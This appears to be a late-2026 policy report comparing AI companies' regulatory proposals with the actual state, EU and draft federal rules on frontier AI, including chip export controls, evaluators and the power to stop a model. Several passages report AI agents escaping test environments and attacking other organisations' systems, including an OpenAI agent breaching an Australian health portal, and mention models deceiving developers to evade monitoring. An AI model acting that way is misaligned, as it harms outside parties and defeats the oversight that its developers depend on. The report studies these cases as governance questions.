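In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its own production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. Amodei's forecast was roughly right for Anthropic but wrong for the industry, which adopted AI more slowly than he expected.

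His warning about biology is harder to check. In July 2023 he told the Senate that within two to three years there was a substantial risk of AI enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model gave such help. No such attack has happened, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because he predicted only a risk. The most direct test would be to let novices try to make a pathogen with a model's help, but running it in full would be far too dangerous.

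Forecasters outside the leading labs have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. They often measure it by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a human. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best model's horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that it had risen from about five hours to about twelve by early March, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon had previously doubled a little less than twice a year.

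AISI had the same trouble with hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate did not surprise Mowshowitz, because people inside the labs had been saying much the same for months. In this case, the insiders whom critics suspected of hype were closer to METR's estimate than Greenblatt, a careful outsider, was.

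### Sorting the claims

| Claim | What outsiders found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI was not yet doubling the pace of Anthropic's research (August 2026) | METR put one indicator at 1.97 and thought the safety threshold might already have been crossed | Understated |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting flaws | AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index agree | Accurate |
| OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem | A computer checked the proof | Accurate, with credit disputed |
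| Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws | Extra spending may explain the surge, and curl saw little gain | Probably overstated |
| AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 | It wrote about half of new code at Google in 2026 | Overstated |
| Claude led the enzyme discovery | A researcher doubts how independently the agents worked | Uncheckable without the full record |
| AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration | METR agrees, but Anthropic redacted key evidence | Uncheckable by the public |
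| AI could help many people carry out biological attacks by 2026 | No safe test can settle it | Uncheckable |

All but one of the table's claims come from Anthropic or Amodei, so it is not a fair sample of what AI companies say. This is partly because Anthropic gave METR access and published a lot that others could test. Other labs' claims about their internal research have had less outside scrutiny, but that is no reason to think they are more accurate. Outsiders also tend to test what is easy to grade, such as hacking puzzles, while some of the gravest warnings are about events that have not happened.

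### What accuracy says about motive

An accurate warning is some evidence that the lab believes it, since a lab that has seen alarming results is probably worried by them. But a company can also profit from a true warning, much as the bootleggers in Yandle's example profited from the Baptists' warnings. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview was broadly right about the danger, and it also introduced the model to dozens of large companies that might later pay for it.

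A company can also be sincere about a warning that turns out to be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse". OpenAI had no commercial product at the time and was trying to judge a kind of system nobody had dealt with before, though critics had accused it of seeking publicity and GPT-2 was weak by later standards. Cotra and AISI were wrong in the other direction in 2026, and nobody supposes they were lying.

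A company can also mislead people with a true statement. If the actual speedup in August was 1.97, Anthropic was correct to say that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". A senator who read that would still have misjudged how close the company was to its own threshold.

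## What the companies want regulated, from chip sales to training

Legislators who believe all the labs' warnings still need to know what to put in a bill. Critics complain that the labs are clear only about chips, which other companies sell, and vague about their own work. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Amodei's September proposals had "the vague shape of a good idea" but that the details didn't hold up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing soon, but thinks the problem is that "no one knows what that means".

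### What makes a chip rule precise

An export control specifies a product, a performance threshold, the destinations that require a licence, and the agency that grants or refuses it. For American AI chips, the agency is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It scores a chip mainly by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Under the bureau's rule of October 2023, exporting a chip that scores 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. The bureau also divides the score by the chip's area, so that a seller can't escape the rule by replacing one powerful chip with several small ones.

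An exporter can work this out from a data sheet, without anyone judging whether the chip is dangerous. But a company can also design chips to stay under a precise limit. The first version of the rule, in 2022, covered only chips that could also exchange data quickly with one another, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chips in China. The bureau closed the gap a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it runs trained models well. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. The limits would have been nearly useless by then if the bureau had needed an act of Congress to change them.

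### The rules for China

The Trump administration soon relaxed its position. In August 2025 it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25%.

The bureau put the second decision into its rules in January 2026. Until then it had presumed it would refuse a licence for any chip that powerful. It can now consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the same score as the H100, qualifies, but the newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not. The seller must certify that American customers won't face shortages, have an independent laboratory test the chips in the United States, and send China no more than half as many as it sells at home. These terms may not last,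 because Washington has often changed its terms for China.

At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still asking Congress for tighter limits. Mowshowitz names the three bills Amodei wants, in connection with the annual defence bill. As their sponsors introduced them, the MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to adversaries, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are. The AI Overwatch Act would probably matter most for sales to China, because it would take part of the decision away from a president who has relaxed the limits twice.

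### Why Amodei and Huang disagree

In his June essay, Amodei predicted that AI would become the dominant source of military and economic power. He compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He credits export controls with much of America's lead, and wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other but deny them to everyone else.

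Amodei's plan for pacing also depends on the controls. Parekh relays his estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the lead is nine months, a law that delays American progress by four months would leave a lead of five. But if unrestricted chip sales had already cut the lead to three months, the same law would put China ahead.

A Chinese company can get around a limit on chip sales by renting chips in another country, stealing a model's weights, or training its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Amodei has asked for measures against all three, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

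Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the export controls strengthen the rivals they are supposed to hold back. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The customers it lost could buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which could then spend the money on designing better chips. Huang also wants developers everywhere to write their software for American hardware, because switching would then be expensive.

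Huang also supports open-weight models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 24 July he rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter backing them. Three days later Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter control of chips and distillation. In September the heads of the other large companies backed Amodei's essay within hours, but Huang did not.

Huang is right that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. But the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed their sale, so more exports would not have prevented the rivalry. His argument is also weaker if China can't get the machines it needs to make advanced chips. Who is right therefore depends largely on how long America and its allies can withhold those machines, and both Huang and Amodei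 have a stake in the answer.

The controls mainly hurt chipmakers and Chinese buyers. After the US government restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer needed. If a ban now stopped the sale of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, Nvidia would lose $2.25 billion in revenue and the government would lose $750 million from its 25% share. An American lab would lose nothing, and its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips.

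If chips were scarce, Nvidia would lose less from limits on sales to China, because it could sell the same chips elsewhere, and American buyers would get them sooner. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China.

A lab's support for chip controls is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on itself. Anthropic's position does conflict with some of its financial interests, though. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company, and Amodei still opposes Nvidia's chip sales to China. He also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers with links to the Chinese Communist Party.

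### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026), a longer document released with Amodei's June essay, set out what a law should require of developers. The law would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only a few million dollars, the financial conditions mostly determine which companies the law covers. They address much of Sacks's complaint about the compute threshold, because a startup could exceed it and still be exempt. The condition on research spending is meant to cover a rich lab that has no product to sell.

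Anthropic had accepted a higher threshold the year before, when it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. It called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP "an acceptable starting point", but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

Under the June framework, a company would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Every six months it would publish a report on these risks, covering the models it sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. The company would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring would also count if it materially increased the risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

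An outside evaluator would read the unredacted report, test the company's strongest models and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions were fair. To keep labs from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random. This would have addressed much of the criticism of its leaked draft in October.

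The framework also covers security. A company would have to protect its weights, training systems and research secrets from outsiders and its own staff. It would also have to attack its own defences regularly and tell the government what kinds of weakness it found.

Anthropic was less definite about blocking a model. Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should have the power to block or deter a release, but the framework offers lawmakers "a range of options" and says that they could begin with a lighter one. In the approach it describes most fully, an agency could act in four situations:

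- The company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe after all safeguards.

The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

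Anthropic also listed safeguards that lawmakers might add, and two of them would greatly reduce this power. One would make the agency go to court for every remedy, and the other would forbid it to act on its own assessment of a danger. If government scientists thought a model dangerous but the company and its evaluator did not, the agency could then act only if it showed that the evaluator was unfit or had been rushed. The idea of sending the government to court, which appears in the October draft, was therefore already present in June, but only as one of several options.

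None of the remedies in the June framework would have let the government stop a training run.

### What Amodei added in November

Amodei's five principles of 30 November would apply rules much earlier in a model's development. A lab would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process so officials could not decide in secret. The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

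Parekh observes that the power to block training and the principle on pacing together come close to a licence to train, even where no danger is imminent. The leaked draft from six weeks earlier would have let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei says labs have used models for years for tasks such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without any human understanding how, which he thinks no company should allow. To set a limit between these extremes, he proposes a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. It would last 60 to 90 days for any significantly more capable model, and an agency could extend it substantially.

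If a lab finished training such a model on 1 March and the wait was 75 days, researchers working on capabilities would have to use the previous model until 15 May, while colleagues could study the new one for faults. The wait would apply without anyone having to decide which research tasks were too dangerous to automate. The rule would still need to define "significantly" more capable, since a lab could otherwise describe every new model as a small improvement.

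The fifth principle, pacing, is the least definite. In September Amodei suggested two methods. The government could limit the computation that labs spend on capabilities research, or it could block models that reach a given level of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second, because it rewards a lab for making its models safer, while a limit on computation only slows the lab down.

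The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on computation to a capability threshold. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials using that power would have to make contested judgements. Computation is easier to measure than risk. Parekh notes that a limit on computation, unlike a capability threshold, would directly reduce demand for chips. The limit would also be awkward for Anthropic, given how much computing it has promised to buy.

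Amodei was clearer that the law should not replace ordinary liability. Under his approach, a company that failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the resulting harm, even if it had complied with every safety rule. This is nearly the opposite of the Illinois liability bill OpenAI supported in April.

### OpenAI's two plans

In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a mandatory test for the most capable models before public release. CAISI, the federal testing body, would run the test once it had enough skilled staff. It could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The lab would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the lab could release the model without penalty.

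Suppose five labs each submit four models a year and CAISI can finish 12 evaluations on time. Eight models would then be released without a completed test, and a lab that feared a bad result would have a reason to submit when the queue was longest. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that shares OpenAI's title, makes the same criticism and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also gives OpenAI some credit, because a system in which no single official can stop a release protects an important liberal value. But publishing a test result or suing after a catastrophe does not undo the harm.

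OpenAI's plan also covers earlier stages, in less detail. Organisations certified by CAISI would regularly assess labs above some level of capability. They would start with progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), powerful models in internal use, security and internal monitoring. OpenAI concedes that governments can't yet reliably measure progress towards RSI, and wants CAISI to develop the measures with the labs and other experts. Khan considers this role in developing the measures the labs' most lasting source of influence, because "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous".

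The plan also depends on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. Leaving a definition for later can hold up a law for years. Khan gives the example of a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled on a definition of an attack serious enough to report.

OpenAI was vaguer about chips than the critics' complaint suggests. It asked policymakers to "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and invest in computing and energy, but did not say which loopholes it meant.

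OpenAI was much more definite about what states should leave alone. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked states to limit themselves to requiring published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He wanted federal experts to handle technical testing and anything that touched on national security. States would then learn a good deal about a dangerous model but be unable to stop it.

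Altman has also proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and make advanced AI available to the countries and companies that followed them. In early summer, AI executives offered common standards to the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept only if governments and civil society help set the standards and the standards are enforceable.

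The statement that Altman and Brockman signed on 30 November addresses how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. According to Constantin, they think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for exceeding it, and Parekh notes that they gave the government no role.

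In June OpenAI had written that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should go through a democratic process. It is hard to call an agreement among the leading labs democratic, or to argue that those labs are not a special interest group. The two plans could work together, with the law requiring tests and the labs agreeing on limits, but the labs would then keep the more important decision for themselves.

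### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that AI with all of a person's cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. He hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that the body's reviews could later become a condition of selling a model.

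The 30-day period is definite, but by the time it begins, a lab may already have used the model internally for months. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. This would extend oversight to the stage before release, but it leaves open who could order the slowdown and for how long.

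The other companies have mostly praised this plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Suleyman endorsed it, and that Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Sacks, who strongly dislikes licensing, also saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation, so the plan probably requires little of the labs at first.

Microsoft had gone further in May 2023, when Brad Smith proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. Companies would also have had to give notice of large training runs and know who their customers were. Musk had asked for even stricter measures that March, when he signed an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. He was setting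 up xAI at about the same time. Meta has asked for the least. In July, Axios heard that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing a memo of his own.

In the table, a request is "specific" if the company has said what someone must do and when, and "general" if it has named only an aim or a type of rule. Microsoft's entries come mostly from its 2023 plan, and xAI's come from Musk's endorsements. "Absent" is less certain for the last four companies than for Anthropic and OpenAI, which published full plans. An endorsement or a summary can leave out requests the company made elsewhere.

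| Activity | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Specific | General | Absent | Specific | Absent | Absent |
| Training | General | General | General | General | Absent | General |
| Internal use | Specific | General | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI-run research | Specific | General | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
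| Security | Specific | General | Absent | General | Absent | Absent |
| Release | Specific | Specific | Specific | General | Absent | General |
| Use after release | Specific | General | Absent | General | Absent | Absent |

### Whether the complaint is fair

In 2023 the complaint was mostly fair. The labs did discuss regulating their own work. Altman wanted licences, and Amodei wanted tests during development and before release. But Altman did not say how capable a model must be to need a licence, and Amodei did not say what result should count as failing a test. By contrast, a chipmaker could already look up the exact chip performance at which it needed a licence to sell to China.

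The complaint was probably fairest in 2025, when Anthropic wanted the government to block exports of certain chips but asked only for disclosure for its own models. OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws.

By December 2026, the criticism that AI companies' calls for regulation are vague was no longer true of Anthropic, which had made specific requests about nearly every stage of its work. It was also a poor description of OpenAI and Google, whose clearest requests concern tests before release. It is still fair about training, where no company has made a specific request. A limit on training is also the rule likely to burden a lab the most. The leading labs already do some testing, disclosure and security work, so specific requests in those areas commit them to less. The main exception is the waiting period, though the AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that it would delay progress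 by only a few months.

The labs have a reasonable excuse for leaving out the numbers. Congress let an agency set the 4,800 limit for chips rather than writing it into law, and the agency changed its limits whenever Nvidia found a way around them. A lab could sincerely want strict rules on training and still think a threshold fixed by Congress would be out of date within a year.

But a lab that uses this excuse should want a regulator with similar powers. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In June it proposed that an agency review, at least once a year, which companies the law covers, and in November it wanted to let an agency lengthen the waiting period. But the text it showed congressional offices in October would have barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for a safe model. OpenAI would let CAISI write the tests but not act on the results, and in November it left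 the limits on superintelligence to an agreement among the labs.

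## Which parts of a lab's work current laws and bills cover

The two main laws on frontier AI in force in early December 2026 were California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's heaviest duties begin a year later. The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws, but Congress hasn't passed it.

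The three state laws require a lab to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and they let the state fine the lab for breaking that plan.

### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. At $2 an hour for each chip, a training run of that size costs roughly $56 million.

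Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that also had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. The amended RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, uses the same two thresholds. According to MS Law Group (2026), Illinois modelled its law on the other two and uses the same revenue threshold.

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations if it considers the model equally capable.

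| Law | Takes effect | Compute line | Revenue line | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Modelled on SB 53 | $500 million | 72 hours | Separate maximum for repeat violations |
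| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 10²⁵ | None | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At its recent rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic earns enough to cover a $1 million fine in less than eight minutes, while a fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion. An American lab is therefore more likely to comply to protect its reputation than to avoid the $1 million fine.

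Because of the revenue threshold in the state laws, a lab that raised $20 billion and sold nothing would not count as a large frontier developer, so it could train the strongest model in the world without publishing a plan. The EU's rules would not cover it either, because they apply to models that a company places on the European market.

### Training and the security of weights

None of these laws requires a lab to ask permission before training a model. New York's law comes closest. From January, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not the model it plans to train.

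In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. It must also document how it trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. Officials therefore learn that a powerful model is coming, but these duties don't limit the model's size or how soon the company can start on the next one.

California and New York require large developers to describe in their plans how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Neither state sets a standard for that protection, so a lab can comply by describing modest defences and maintaining them. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the buildings that house it. "Adequate" is vague, but it lets a regulator decide that a company's defences are too weak.

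The rules on reporting theft are weaker still. In both states, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the lab would not have to report it as a theft until someone was hurt, and the copy could have spread widely by then.

### Internal use and AI-run research

The state laws cover models that a lab uses only internally. In California, a large developer's plan must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The plan must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally".

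The lab must send a summary of any such assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the regulator has to agree to a different schedule. Illinois also requires regular summaries, sent to its emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP (2026).

These summaries are confidential in California and New York. They depend on what the lab chose to assess, so a lab that assessed little would have little to summarise. SB 53 would give officials no power to stop a lab from using a model, even if the summary alarmed them.

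The laws cover AI-run research less directly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. If a lab's models had doubled the pace of its research but showed no sign of doing any of these things, the lab could leave the acceleration out of its summary. Officials know METR's estimate for Anthropic because the company invited METR in.

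The EU's voluntary code of practice lists the autonomous improvement of AI models among the possible sources of a loss of control, so a company that signed the safety chapter should consider this risk. But the code explains duties under the AI Act, which has a large exemption for work done before a model reaches the market.

### Release and what happens afterwards

When a developer releases a new frontier model in California or New York, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The model does not have to meet a set threshold, so a lab could release one with troubling results if its own plan allowed it and it published those results.

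Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. An audit can show that a lab kept its commitments, but not that those commitments were adequate.

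The AI Act has more force at this stage. A company whose model poses systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

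The deadlines for reporting serious incidents look strict. New York gives a developer 72 hours once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days, and both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies that signed the European code's safety chapter accept deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

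But the American definition of a serious incident leaves out many of the incidents of 2026. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, nobody was reported hurt, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. It would have required one if the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Even then, the report would have gone to officials in California, not to the Australian government.

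SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. If an employee who works on the risk of serious incidents reports a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, the lab may not punish them for it. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the clause would not clearly protect conversations with METR like the ones at issue in Korbak's dismissal.

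### The European exemption for research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption was meant to let people experiment without first meeting rules for finished products. The exemption became important in 2026, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

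The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the law did not cover such testing because of the exemption. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

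The lawyers have the plain wording on their side if the model was unreleased, since a test before release is exactly what the exemption describes. There are three possible replies:

- **The test reached the real world.** The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent inside someone else's network is certainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.
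- **The model was already on the market.** The exemption ends when the company places the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions built on the same large training run as the same model, so an unreleased version of a model already on sale might not qualify.
- **The company neglected another duty.** A company that sells a model with systemic risk must assess the dangers that could arise from developing it, as well as from its use. The Commission could investigate whether the company had done that properly without claiming that the Act covers the test itself.

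The second reply looks the strongest, but whether it works depends on which model was running. The exemption would probably protect the lab if the model were entirely new and had never been on sale. That is awkward because if a lab kept its strongest model for its own researchers, as some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, European law would restrict that model less than the weaker ones the lab sells.

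### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the bill's June draft closely tracked the three state laws. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) keeps the state laws' disclosure rules and adds licensed evaluators and a power to stop a model.

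It has three tiers, all limited to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
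| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a risk framework; register; undergo a yearly audit; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

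Counting AI spending instead of revenue changes which companies are covered. A startup with $30 million in annual revenue that spends $700 million a year on AI is too small for the main state duties, but it would be a large developer under the bill. A company with $600 million in revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI would have the main state duties but would not be a large developer under the bill. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted coverage tied to substantial investment in AI.

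Because a company must exceed both figures, the lab with $20 billion and no product would still be in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents, and the government could stop its work in an emergency, but it would not need a framework or an evaluator. Anthropic's June proposal closed this gap by covering any company that passed either a revenue or a spending threshold.

**Frameworks.** The bill would require a large developer's published framework to explain how the developer decides whether to release each model and whether to use it internally. The state laws require something similar but leave the content mostly to the lab. Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. A lab could then break the law by publishing a framework that falls short of these requirements.

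The bill also widens the definition of a serious incident to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes another sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, on an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. She called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, the lab would report to the Commerce Department in confidence, state attorneys general could opt in to see the reports, and Congress would get a yearly summary without names.

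**Evaluators.** The largest labs would each have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were good enough. The evaluator would see unredacted records and examine internal use as well as release. If it recommended changes, the lab would have 14 days to say what it would do, and the evaluator would then say whether it thought that was adequate.

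The first of two weaknesses is that the evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $100 billion. Many people would refuse that bet, particularly since the lab would collect much of the benefit while people outside the lab bore most of the damage.

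Second, a lab could be penalized for denying access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but not for rejecting the evaluator's advice. The public would see a redacted version of the evaluator's report, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment, but the lab could carry on unless the danger was imminent.

An evaluator would have some reason to be strict, because it would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. But the bill would protect it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an evaluator that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it.

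### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state law grants such a power. The power would extend to training runs, which even Anthropic's June framework did not cover.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A 2% chance of a million deaths within three years might therefore qualify, although a judge might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

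An order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, and could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The company would have 10 days from receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request. The provisional order would expire no later than 45 days after the company received it, unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it.

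Before the final order, courts could hear only claims that the law was unconstitutional. After that, a federal court in Washington could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, required the government to persuade a judge before it could stop anything.

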